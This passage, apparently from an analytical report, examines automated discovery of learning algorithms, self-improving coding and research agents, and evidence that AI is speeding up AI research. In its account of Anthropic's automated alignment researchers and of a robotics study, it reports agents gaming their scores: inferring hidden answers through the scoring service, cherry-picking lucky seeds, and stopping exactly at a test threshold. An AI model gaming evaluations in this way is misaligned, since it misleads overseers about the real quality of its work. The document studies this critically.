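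The rule improved as the researchers added more games, more varied games and more playing time. A rule from five years earlier, which Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) trained only on toy problems, had reached no more than decent scores on Atari. But training at a larger scale is expensive. According to *GREMLIN* (2026), a small-scale follow-up that ran for 225 million steps, Disco57 took about 600 million steps in each of the 57 games to reach its best form, or 34 billion in all. This kind of search needs few human ideas but a lot of hardware, which fits the view that computing power would become the limit once people no longer were.

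DiscoRL also bears on doubts that machines can invent concepts. The extra predictions came to track things nobody had asked for, such as whether a large reward was coming up and how varied the agent's next actions would be. Cao and Yang would presumably object, correctly, that people had made room for these predictions and that a game score decided which ones were kept. But people had not defined what the predictions should track, and working that out had taken human researchers years.

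All of these tests were games, which run fast and produce a score automatically. DiscoRL is good evidence that a program can find a better learning rule when it can score thousands of attempts quickly, but much weaker evidence about the rules for training a large language model.

### Language models as the source of changes

A random change to a program usually makes it worse or stops it running at all. A language model trained on a large amount of code can propose changes that run and have some reason behind them. Google DeepMind's FunSearch used a language model this way to look for mathematical constructions, but *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) reports that only 4 of 140 runs reached FunSearch's best-known result.

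Google DeepMind (2025) followed it with AlphaEvolve. The user describes the problem in words and supplies a starting program, which can be naive. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the user usually writes the evaluator as well. Language models from Google's Gemini family rewrite some of the better programs found so far. The evaluator then runs and scores the new versions, and the best ones go into the next round.

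AlphaEvolve found a better way to schedule tasks in Google's data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing power, according to Google Cloud. It also made a kernel used in training Gemini 23% faster. A kernel is low-level code that carries out a particular calculation on a chip. The faster kernel cut Gemini's training time by 1%, which implies, by Amdahl's law, that the original kernel had taken only about a twentieth of that time.

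A 1% saving on a run of that size is worth a lot of money, but it is small next to the usual rate of software progress. If efficiency improves threefold a year, it improves by 1% about every three days. AlphaEvolve would need to find about a hundred such savings a year to match the progress that researchers at Google and elsewhere were already making.

The kernel was also much easier to find than Lion or DiscoRL, because a program can check whether a kernel is better without training a model. A faster kernel does the same calculation as the old one, so the program can compare their outputs and time both versions. AlphaEvolve improved the code that runs Gemini's learning algorithm but did not change the algorithm itself.

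A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described a much wider range of uses. According to a summary on daily.dev, the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of a Transformer, and the software company Schrödinger made training a chemistry model four times faster. These gains are far larger than 1%, perhaps partly because experts had already spent years working on Google's own training code.

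AlphaEvolve has since found learning algorithms too. In *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs*, Google DeepMind used it to look for better ways to learn games like poker, in which players cannot see everything. One result, a new form of regret minimisation, outperformed the best existing methods. In regret minimisation, a player keeps adjusting its strategy according to how much better it could have done. In small games of this kind, a computer can calculate exactly how much a perfect opponent would win against a strategy, so a search has a far better evaluator than it would for a language model.

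Other researchers are automating more of the procedure. AlphaEvolve uses a fixed method for deciding which earlier programs to build on. *EvoX* (2026) evolves that method along with the programs, and did better than AlphaEvolve on most of nearly 200 tasks. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar loop to the research agent's own code.

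Designing the evaluator has been harder to automate than writing the programs. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematical work and found that they spent many months revising their goals and scoring rules as they worked out what they wanted. They often discovered a constraint only when the system produced a solution that broke it.

### Algorithms that come with a proof

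In some fields, people know exactly what they want. The Fourier transform breaks a signal, such as a sound recording, into the frequencies that make it up. Since the 1960s, the standard method has taken a number of steps proportional to n × log n for a signal of n measurements. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that compute the transform, and multiply whole numbers, in very slightly fewer steps, according to computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). Mathematicians had widely believed that n × log n was the best possible for multiplication, according to David Harvey's note on the new algorithm.

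Seven weeks later, OpenAI settled the question for the Fourier transform in linear circuits, the standard model that theorists use. A linear circuit can compute the transform in about n × √(log n) operations, and none can do it in fewer. Andreas Maier reported in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (December 2026) that the proof has passed Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal argument.

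On the same day, 24 November, OpenAI released a new algorithm for linear programming, the problem of finding the best plan under fixed constraints. In earlier efficient methods, the number of arithmetic steps could grow with the number of digits in the input numbers, but in the new one it doesn't. Sophie Huiberts, who works on optimisation, wrote in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026) that she had counted finding such an algorithm among the two big open problems of her field.

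People had looked for these algorithms for decades, so the results can't be explained by a search space that already contained the answer. The October results came out alongside hundreds of others from an unreleased model. It had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each, and had solved or made progress on 372 of them (about 9%). A human mathematician who failed that often might produce few results in a career, but this failure rate matters little for a model if people can tell which attempts succeeded, and a proof lets them do that.

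A proof also shows that the algorithm works for every input of every size, including inputs that no one has tried, but not that the algorithm is useful. For a million measurements, n × √(log n) is about 4.5 times smaller than n × log n, but both expressions leave out a constant multiplier. If the new method's multiplier were ten times larger, it would be no faster until the signal had about 2^100 measurements, more than any computer could store. An engineer can still find out which method is faster in practice by timing both.

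### Why a learning algorithm is harder to judge

No one has proved that Lion is better than Adam, and it is hard to see what exactly one would prove, because which is better depends on the model, the data and the length of training. Researchers have no theory that predicts this from the algorithms' formulas, so they have to train models with both and compare the results.

Scoring candidate algorithms takes a lot of computing. In the search that produced Lion, scoring a candidate meant training a small model for up to 20 minutes on one chip. Each run scored between 20,000 and 30,000 candidates, and the whole project used about 3,000 chip-days. The models that Chen and colleagues cared about could take more than 10,000 times as much computing to train. Scoring 25,000 candidates at that size would have taken one chip about 9,500 years, so the search had to rely on small models.

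Results from small models were misleading. Late in a search, scores on the small tasks often kept rising while performance on larger tasks fell, because the programs were adapting to quirks of the small ones. In half of the runs, this began early. Luck is part of the problem. If 25,000 equally good candidates were each scored with some random error, the highest score would typically be about four standard deviations above the average, even though that candidate was no better than the rest. Chen and colleagues dealt with this by testing promising candidates on tasks ten times larger, and then testing the survivors on tasks a hundred times larger. The largest runs were still at least another hundred times larger than that.

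Even a careful comparison of optimisers may hold only under the conditions tested. For one image model, Chen and colleagues found that AdamW worked best with a batch size of 256 (the number of examples the model processes before each update), while Lion worked best with 4,096. At a batch size of 32,000, Lion was 2.5 percentage points more accurate than AdamW. Below 64, they expect it to be no better. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that many optimisers beat AdamW in short training runs, but that AdamW narrowed the gap with some of them as training went on. It also found that earlier comparisons had often not followed current best practice for tuning each optimiser, which can make a new one look better than it is.

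An algorithm can also gain from scale, as the Transformer did, so a search that relies on small models may discard the most valuable candidates. This is a practical example of Cao and Yang's verifier gap. DiscoRL is the encouraging exception, since a rule discovered with small agents also worked for larger ones. Knowing how often that happens would be very useful.

### What remains of the human-bottleneck premise

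According to the human-bottleneck argument, people must find new algorithms, or at least approve them. A system may weaken this argument a lot or a little, depending on which parts people supplied.

| System | Where the candidates came from | What proposed the changes | What judged the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoML-Zero | Basic operations that people listed | Random changes | Small image tasks |
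| Lion | AdamW and functions that people listed | Random changes | Small models, then larger ones |
| DiscoRL | A network whose form people designed | Calculated adjustments | Game scores |
| AlphaEvolve | A starting program from the user | Language models | Usually a test that the user wrote |
| OpenAI's 2026 algorithms | Any mathematical argument | An unreleased OpenAI model | Proof |

The claim that people must find the algorithms is false as it stands. Search programs have found things nobody had thought of, including Lion's way of weighting past gradients, the predictions that DiscoRL arrived at, and a Fourier transform that takes n × √(log n) operations. People also contribute much less to the candidates than they used to, having gone from supplying a list of expert-made layers to stating a problem.

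A defender of the argument can make a narrower claim, that people are needed to find the learning algorithms that matter most. On the published evidence, this is still true. People found both the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule, which account for most of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could trace, and no search program has found anything with comparable gains. But most of these searches started with random changes and tiny budgets, and the model behind OpenAI's results is a far stronger source of ideas than anything Chen and colleagues had in 2023. If a shortage of ideas were the only obstacle, I would not expect the narrower claim to hold for long.

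The claim about approval has weakened more for some kinds of work than for others. Lean can check a proof, and a timer and a comparison of outputs are enough to approve a kernel. Approving a learning algorithm requires a series of increasingly large training runs. A program could carry out most of these runs if people had chosen the tasks and the baseline to beat. The last run is so expensive that a company will probably want a person to decide whether to pay for it.

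People now limit the search for better learning algorithms mostly through two tasks, writing good tests and choosing which large training runs to fund. Both would matter less if someone found a test on small models that took little compute and reliably predicted results on large ones. An AI model could then try thousands of learning algorithms and, even if nine in ten failed, find more good ones than human researchers do today.

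## Whether AI agents can carry out research and improve their own methods

A search program like AlphaEvolve repeats a procedure that people designed, whereas an AI agent can choose its next experiment and edit its own code. An agent consists of a language model and the ordinary software around it, which researchers call the harness. The harness determines which tools the model can use, what information it receives at each step and what happens when an attempt fails. So an agent that is good at programming can change how it works by editing the harness, without changing the model.

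### Three meanings of self-improvement

Researchers use "self-improvement" for three different activities.

| What the agent improves | Example | What is better when the next project starts |
|---|---|---|
| A model | It finds a better way to train a spam filter | The spam filter |
| Its own tools and instructions | It writes itself a tool for searching code | The agent, on tasks where the tool helps |
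| The process by which it improves | It gets better at picking which changes to itself to try | Every later attempt to improve the agent |

Self-improvement is recursive only if the agent works on its own tools or on its own improvement process. An agent that trains a better spam filter is no more capable when it begins its next project. If it trains a better language model, a company can build the next agent on that model, but then people have carried out the step that makes the improvement recursive.

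*Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes a model that Frontis.AI and Tsinghua University trained to do machine-learning engineering. The training raised its medal rate in a set of data-science competitions from 39% to 61%. Its developers present this as a step towards recursive self-improvement. The model did become better at building models, but people designed and ran the training, and it has not built its own successor.

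Researchers use the term "improver" for the part of a system that proposes changes to the system. A coding agent may be its own improver. A better file-editing tool helps such an agent fix other people's programs and rewrite its own, so better tools might make it a better improver, but this is hard to measure. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) defines a successor's true quality as how much better it is at producing its own successor, which takes a long time to assess. Most experimenters measure a benchmark score instead.

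### From proof to testing

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, proposed the strictest form of self-improvement in 2003. His Gödel machine is a theoretical program that can rewrite its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. It looks for a proof that

expected utility with the rewrite > expected utility without it

where utility is the score that its designers want it to maximise. The code it can rewrite includes the code that searches for proofs, so the machine can improve the process by which it improves. Because every rewrite needs a proof, the machine cannot adopt a change that merely did well in a few lucky tests.

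According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), such a self-rewriting system became feasible to build only when powerful language-model agents arrived, and even then researchers had to give up the proofs. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool for running tests. A tool that suits a coding agent in one setup may confuse it in another, even if it seems bound to help. The result also depends heavily on how developers trained the underlying model, and, as with learning algorithms, no theory predicts it.

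The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change that an agent makes to itself. It starts with a single coding agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that can run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents that score well and have few descendants. The chosen agent reads the logs of its own attempts at a benchmark, proposes one new feature for itself and programs it. The system then tests the modified agent and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code, even if its score has fallen.

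Keeping the weaker agents helped. The best agent's ancestors include two that scored worse than their parents. A version of the system that kept only the latest agent did worse overall, because a single bad change made later improvements harder.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks it was given from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs in Python projects, compared with 20% for the original agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves more precise tools for viewing and editing files, and had started making several attempts at a task and choosing the best.

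These changes also improved the agent when it ran on other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent that evolved on SWE-bench solved 59.5% of the tasks, compared with 19% for the original agent. The gains carried over less evenly between benchmarks. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench doubled the original's score on Polyglot, but the one that evolved on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20% to 24.5%.

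The system improved its own tools and working methods, but it could not change its model's parameters, its tests or the rules for choosing and archiving agents. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that is better at coding is also better at improving itself. As evidence, they report that gains soon tapered off in a version where the original agent made every change.

Later work has weakened that assumption. An agent's own score can be a poor guide to how well its descendants will do. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, one of the successors that *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes, therefore rates agents by their descendants. Two other systems, the earlier Gödel Agent and the later Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves, though these edits don't necessarily improve it.

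### Research on a problem that people chose

In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which AI agents worked on an open problem in AI safety. If AI systems become more capable than people, people will have to train them without being able to judge all of their work. Researchers study a small version of this problem by training a strong model on examples labeled by a weaker one. Some of the labels are wrong, and the researchers look for a training method that makes the strong model perform better than the weak one.

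Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. They scored each method by

share of the gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − teacher's score)

where the score with correct labels is what the student achieves if it trains on the right answers. For example, if the teacher scored 60% and a student with correct labels 80%, a student that reached 70% would have recovered half the gap.

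In Anthropic's *automated alignment researchers*, two human researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and recovered at most 23% of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, a total of 800 hours, and recovered 97%. The agents proposed ideas, designed and ran the experiments, and shared their findings on a forum. Their work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

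The gap between 97 and 23 overstates the agents' advantage. If the two people worked eight hours a day, the agents had about seven times as many hours, and they could also build on the researchers' versions of the earlier methods. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so the test data guided their search. Some gamed the score, for instance by trying many random starting points and keeping the one that happened to score best, or by using the scoring service to work out hidden answers. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others.

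People also made the choices that are hardest to automate. They picked the problem, built the data sets and decided how to score the results. They gave each agent a different, loosely worded direction to start from. Without those directions, the agents soon settled on a few approaches and progressed more slowly. Salvaggio feared this would happen with copies of one model, but a short instruction to each copy was enough to prevent it.

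A better test of the agents' ideas is whether they work on new data. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that the best method recovered 94% of the gap on a new maths data set and 47% on a new coding one, which was still twice what the human-tuned methods recovered on coding. Another of the agents' methods worked on maths but failed on coding, because it relied on an ability that the student model mostly lacked in coding.

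Wen and colleagues then tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they did not get a clear enough signal from the larger model, and they tried only one way of getting it. They also used a method that had recovered 78% of the gap rather than the one that had recovered 97%, so the agents' best idea might still have worked. Still, the failure shows that a good result on small models may not carry over to a large one, as with the search that produced Lion.

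These agents did far better than those in Owen and Bye's experiment, which achieved only 15% of the improvement from a human method. But Owen and Bye compared their agents with a technique that researchers had thought good enough to publish, while Wen and colleagues compared theirs with a week of human work tuning existing methods. On a problem with quick experiments and a clear score, agents can now beat a short human effort by a wide margin. Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck for such work is becoming the design of evaluators that agents can optimise without gaming them, rather than coming up with ideas.

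### Making training code faster

Anthropic also tests each new Claude model by asking it to speed up code that trains a small AI model as much as possible. The code must still pass the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

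The 52-fold speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, as Anthropic points out, so it does not mean that the company can train its models 52 times faster. AlphaEvolve saved only 1% on Gemini's training code, which was already well tuned. The human figure covers a single working day at most, so it does not show what a person could achieve in a month. Faster code still trains the model with the same learning algorithm, so the test gives little evidence about whether AI agents can find a better one.

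The comparison between models is more useful because each model faced the same task. In eleven months the speed-up grew about 17-fold, from below the human figure to far above it. This is strong evidence that agents have become better at a kind of research in which a computer can check every attempt in minutes.

The researcher Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, also from 2026, has about the simplest design for this kind of work. According to Srikanth and colleagues, it repeatedly edits a single piece of work and keeps each edit that improves a validation score. OpenAI has the broader goal of building an automated researcher, and aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 as a step towards it. Its agents logged a large amount of work that month, but this does not show whether they could take a vague question from a colleague and come back with a finding.

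In all of these projects, agents improve a model or the code that trains it. The agents do not change themselves, so even good results are not evidence of recursive self-improvement.

### Rewriting a research agent

Srikanth and colleagues at the company Weco AI tried to improve the research agent itself. Their system, AIDE², contains two agents, a worker and an editor. The worker receives a program, a score to improve and a fixed budget in dollars. Its tasks include training machine-learning models, writing algorithms for programming contests and improving the harnesses of other agents. The editor reads the code and results of earlier workers and rewrites the best one. The system then runs the new worker on all the tasks and keeps it if its average score on data hidden from the workers beats the best so far.

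The worker used Gemini 3 Flash and the editor used Claude Opus 4.7 throughout. The worker's budget was also fixed, so it could improve only by making better use of its model and money.

In eight days the editor proposed 99 rewrites, and the system accepted seven. The worker's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749 on the same tasks.

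The original worker always built on its highest-scoring program, so nearly all its attempts descended from one draft. The final worker spreads its effort over five strategies, and every five steps it tries a different strategy on the best program so far. It also sends the model a short summary of past attempts instead of the whole history, which made a typical prompt between 7 and 50 times shorter, depending on the benchmark, and left money for more attempts. One new rule, meant to stop the worker from picking programs that had scored well by luck, never changed which program it picked in the later tests.

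The gains carried over to new tasks. On four benchmarks not used in the run, the final worker did at least as well as the engineers' agent. One benchmark involved improving a physics-based weather model, which was unlike any of the original tasks. The final worker found much the same improvement in all three attempts, while the original worker and the engineers' agent each found a comparable one at most once.

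The final worker also gamed its scores less often, although nobody had selected for this. In a test on low-level chip code, Srikanth and colleagues checked whether code that looked faster on its own also sped up real training. The original worker produced misleading gains in 55% of 38 cases, the final worker in 32% and the engineers' agent in 39%.

The gains appeared to be levelling off. The worker from step 47 did better than the final one, from step 85, on two of the four new benchmarks. Srikanth and colleagues also restarted the process from the step-47 worker several times, running 50 more rounds each time, and the final scores again averaged about 0.78. That may be close to the best this harness can do with this model on these tasks.

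Despite the paper's title, the eight-day run was not fully recursive. The engineers' agent was the editor throughout, and none of the changes that improved the worker also improved the editor. The run shows that one agent can improve another agent's code, which is useful, but this kind of progress does not necessarily speed up.

Srikanth and colleagues ran a separate test for recursion, which they call an ignition test. They made the step-47 worker the editor and compared it with the engineers' agent in the same role. Each editor had three runs of 50 rounds, starting from the same worker. The runs ended at an average of 0.780 with the self-improved editor and 0.782 with the engineers' agent. The runs varied too much to tell which editor was better, and Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive.

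### Better products and better improvers

Few studies run an ignition test. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 114 studies of self-improving systems, 90 of which describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. It separated claims about the product (the final system) from claims about the process that produced it. The table covers those 90.

| Claim | What tests it | Studies that did this |
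|---|---|---|
| The final system is better | Trying it on tasks that nobody used to choose it | 54 of 90 |
| Gains build up over the rounds | Testing the system separately at several points | 27 of the 45 that make this claim |
| The process works reliably | Running all of it at least twice and testing each result | 20 of 90 |
| The improver has become better | Giving the old and new improvers the same starting system and budget | 4 of the 26 that make this claim |

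These figures may be too generous. An AI assistant did the first round of classification, and a human then independently classified a random sample. Where the two disagreed, a third reader sided with the human in 174 of 177 cases. In that sample, 45% of the studies that call their systems recursive had tested the final system on unused tasks, compared with 60% in the table. A human coder checked all the comparisons of improvers, so the 4 out of 26 result is more reliable.

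A score can rise even when the product isn't improving. In a robotics study that the audit describes, the system accepted a series of changes that had all passed its tests, but the robot never completed the task in 123 rounds. The test counted an arm as reaching its target if it came within a certain distance, and the agent learned to stop exactly at that distance.

Luck can also make a process look productive. Suppose an improver makes 99 proposals that have no effect, each gets a score with some random error, and the system accepts any that beats the best score so far. It will accept 4.2 of them on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.9. In one full run, AIDE² accepted seven of its 99 proposals, which is above that average but within the range of chance. It accepted two and four in its other two full runs, so the average over all three was 4.3.

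The number of accepted changes is very weak evidence of progress, but AIDE² may still have achieved something. Luck would not explain its gains on four new benchmarks, and the calculation assumes that the errors are independent, which they would not be for agents facing the same tasks.

It is even harder to show that the improver has become better, because the system it works on changes at the same time. A later improver may achieve less because the easy gains have gone, or more because an earlier change made new ones possible. To control for these effects, Chen and colleagues recommend a swap test, in which the old and new improvers start from identical copies of the same system with the same budget. The ignition test is an example of a swap test.

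The Darwin Gödel Machine compared a version whose improver could change with one whose improver stayed fixed, and found that letting it change helped over a whole run. But the two versions produced different agents along the way, so after the first few rounds their improvers were working on different code. The comparison was therefore not a swap test, and it doesn't show that a later improver would beat an earlier one from the same starting point.

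### A better improver with shrinking gains

Four studies in the audit claimed a better improver and ran a swap test with equal budgets. Three found that the newer improver did better, and the fourth, STOP, had mixed results. STOP was an early system in which a program for improving code worked on itself. The improved version did better with GPT-4, but not with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Recursive self-improvement may need a model above a certain level of ability, as Yudkowsky suspected.

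*MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest positive result. Its system can change an agent's training data, its harness and, through light training, its model. A scheduler decides which to change next, and another agent revises the scheduler's instructions after each round. All of these roles run on the model being improved, a small open model from the Qwen family, so the system gets no help from a stronger model.

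The first round raised the average score on four benchmarks of coding, science and maths by 10.9 points. Tan and colleagues then made two copies of the resulting system. With the same budget, the original improver raised one copy's score by a further 4.9 points and the revised improver raised the other's by 7.2, about one and a half times as much. The tests used tasks that the system had not seen.

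The gains shrank even when the improver was revised after every round, from 10.9 points in the first round to 7.2 in the second and 1.4 in the fifth. Without the revisions, they fell to 0.7. Six leading models that used a version of the system to improve only their harnesses gained 7.3 points on average in the first round, 2.8 in the second and 1.2 in the third.

An improver can therefore get better while progress slows down, and the growth model behind the case for an explosion allows for this. If each new improver works one and a half times as fast as the last, but each improvement takes three times as much work, then each round takes twice as long as the one before. A successful swap test shows that the feedback exists, but not that r, the returns to research, is above 1.

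The shrinking gains are not good evidence of a low r either. By the third round, four of the six leading models were scoring about 94%, which left only about six points to gain, and points near the top of a benchmark are harder to get.

Tan and colleagues give a deeper reason to expect a limit. They describe their system as an amplifier, which arranges abilities a model already has but cannot create knowledge the model lacks. New information has to come from outside, such as from documents, experiments or people. This limit applies most clearly to the harness. Better tools and notes improve a model's work, but only until it is making full use of its abilities. To go further, the system would have to find a better learning algorithm or better data, then use it to train a stronger model. Zhang and colleagues say the Darwin Gödel Machine could in principle rewrite its own training code, but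 they left this out because training a large model costs so much.

### A convincing test

A convincing experiment would start by repeating a swap test enough times to rule out luck. Three runs for each improver, as in the ignition test, are far too few unless the difference is very large. Researchers would need about 16 runs of each improver to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the usual variation between runs (one standard deviation), and about 63 to have the same chance of detecting a difference half that size. The eight-day run of AIDE² had about 100 steps, so a 50-step run would take about four days. Sixteen runs of each improver would take roughly four months of computing in total, though a company could do them in parallel.

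The experimenters should score the results on tasks that neither improver has seen, with an evaluator that the system cannot change. If an AI model does the scoring, it should not share the weaknesses of the model that guided the search. The audit cites an experiment in which the share of a model's answers that its own judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same mistakes.

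To find out whether improvement speeds up, the experimenters would have to repeat the swap test over several generations. Measuring the cost of reaching a fixed score with each improver would be better than measuring how many points it gains, because the cost can keep falling after scores can no longer rise. They would also have to record the cost of producing each new improver. The process would be speeding up only if each generation cost less to produce than the one before. If the second generation did the same job as the first for half the money, but the next improvement took three times as much work, the third generation would cost one and a half times as much to produce as the second, and the process would be slowing down.

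The test would be most informative about the pace of AI progress if the improvers could change learning algorithms and train new models, as well as edit the code around an existing one. Using small models would make the test cheaper. In each generation, the agents would design a training method, train a model with it and use that model as the next improver. Every generation would use the same chips and get no new ideas from people. If each generation took less time than the last to find an equally large improvement, and the methods still worked on much larger models, that would be strong evidence that AI research had begun to speed itself up.

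## How much AI is already speeding up AI research

AI agents can speed up AI research without improving themselves, by helping people write code and run experiments. AI companies report large effects from this help. Their reports are easy to misread because they cover four different quantities, and one can rise a lot while another rises only a little.

| Quantity | What it measures | Example | Why the next quantity rises less |
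|---|---|---|---|
| Code written | Lines of code each engineer adds | 8 times | Researchers do other work besides coding |
| Labour uplift | How many times faster researchers work with AI than without it | 2.8 times | Research needs chips as well as people |
| Rate of software progress | How fast algorithms and data improve | 1.7 times | Hardware also contributes to progress, and its growth has not sped up |
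| Rate of overall progress | How fast models improve from software and hardware together | 1.4 times | |

The example assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that labour and computing power matter equally in research. It also assumes that, without AI's help, a company's hardware would triple and its software efficiency would quadruple each year. The figures change with the assumptions, but a company that writes eight times as much code is very unlikely to be improving its models eight times as fast.

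### Timing programmers with and without AI

The most direct way to measure labour uplift is to time people on similar tasks with and without AI. METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, has reported two trials of this kind. In the first, from early 2025, experienced open-source programmers listed tasks on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

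The second trial began in August 2025, when many programmers were switching to agents such as Claude Code. It covered 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten programmers who had also taken part in the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 newcomers, tasks took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more).

METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because programmers kept their best uses of AI out of the trial. Some refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30 to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20.

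Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can hide most of AI's effect. Suppose a programmer has nine tasks that take 10 hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours without AI and 2 with it. AI cuts the total from 110 hours to 92, or by 16%. The trial will show no effect if the programmer leaves out the last task.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Participants who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than it measured, but can't say by how much. The first trial's most lasting result may be that people misjudged AI's effect on their own speed by about 40 percentage points.

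### Asking people how much faster they are

Surveys cost less than trials and don't require participants to work without AI. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were lower, ranging from 1.4 to 2 times depending on the wording.

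The gap between speed and value arises partly because AI changes which tasks people do. A researcher might use an agent to build an interactive display of some data in an hour instead of a week. If the display hardly matters to the project, the researcher would never have spent a week on it, so the large gain in speed adds little value. The pace of research therefore depends more on the gain in value than on the gain in speed.

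Even the reported gains in value may be too high. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the questions about value. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial.

Anthropic's employees report larger gains. In a March 2026 company survey, their median estimate was a fourfold increase in productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks what the exact survey question was and how long people spent answering it. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one.

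By October, Anthropic staff voting with emoji in informal Slack polls said that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. If people overestimate by a similar factor each time, the rise from 4 to 12 would still show that the speedup is growing. But this holds only if the questions and respondents were also similar, which an informal emoji poll doesn't ensure.

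### What eight times as much code implies

The eightfold rise in code merged per engineer at Anthropic doesn't depend on anyone's impression of their own speed. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out what it would imply for labour uplift. In his simplest model,

labour uplift = M^b

where M is the increase in code and b is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. He assumes that AI does not help with any other work. If coding took half their time, the uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.8. If it took 30%, the uplift is 1.9, and if it took 70%, it is 4.3.

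This model assumes that researchers keep spending the same share of their time on coding. That share may change, but this has little effect on the estimated uplift. If extra code is of little use without more thinking and planning, researchers would spend less time coding, so AI must have made them about 23 times faster at it to produce eight times as much code. The uplift would then be about 2.8. If code can easily replace other work, they would spend nearly all their time coding, so a fourfold speed-up would be enough, and the uplift would be about 3.1.

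The quality of the code matters more. In METR's first trial, programmers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code has become 1.8 times as wordy, the real increase is about 4.4-fold, and the uplift drops to about 2. Engineers may also ask agents for code they would never have bothered to write. For example, Kwa's colleagues have redone a project's entire statistical analysis for one check.

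Kwa doubts that wordiness explains most of the rise. Code per person was 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the quarter after that. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, and he does not think newer models write much wordier code. His central estimate is that coding agents alone made researchers about 2.5 times faster, though others at METR disagree.

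A reader of Kwa's analysis objected that teams can now test more product ideas but find good ones about as often as before. If the same is true of research, engineers could write several times as much code and make few extra discoveries. Kwa's model does not allow for this, because it assumes researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most progress.

Some other popular figures are even less direct. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* values the agents' work at the prices outside customers pay. That measures what goes into research, and a company could double the figure by giving its agents extra, less useful work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also tracks experiments and the company's own index of model capabilities, which are closer to results.

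### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026 METR published the first outside assessment of whether a leading AI company was progressing faster. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. They saw scores for unreleased models but did not try the models.

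The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval leaves out a good deal of uncertainty. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. Other reasonable choices, such as a different assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks varies, give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these choices fit the data about equally well.

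When METR included models from all developers in the analysis, the figure fell to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations. The narrower analysis may have understated Anthropic's earlier scores and so exaggerated the later rise. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, which would make the wider analysis misleading.

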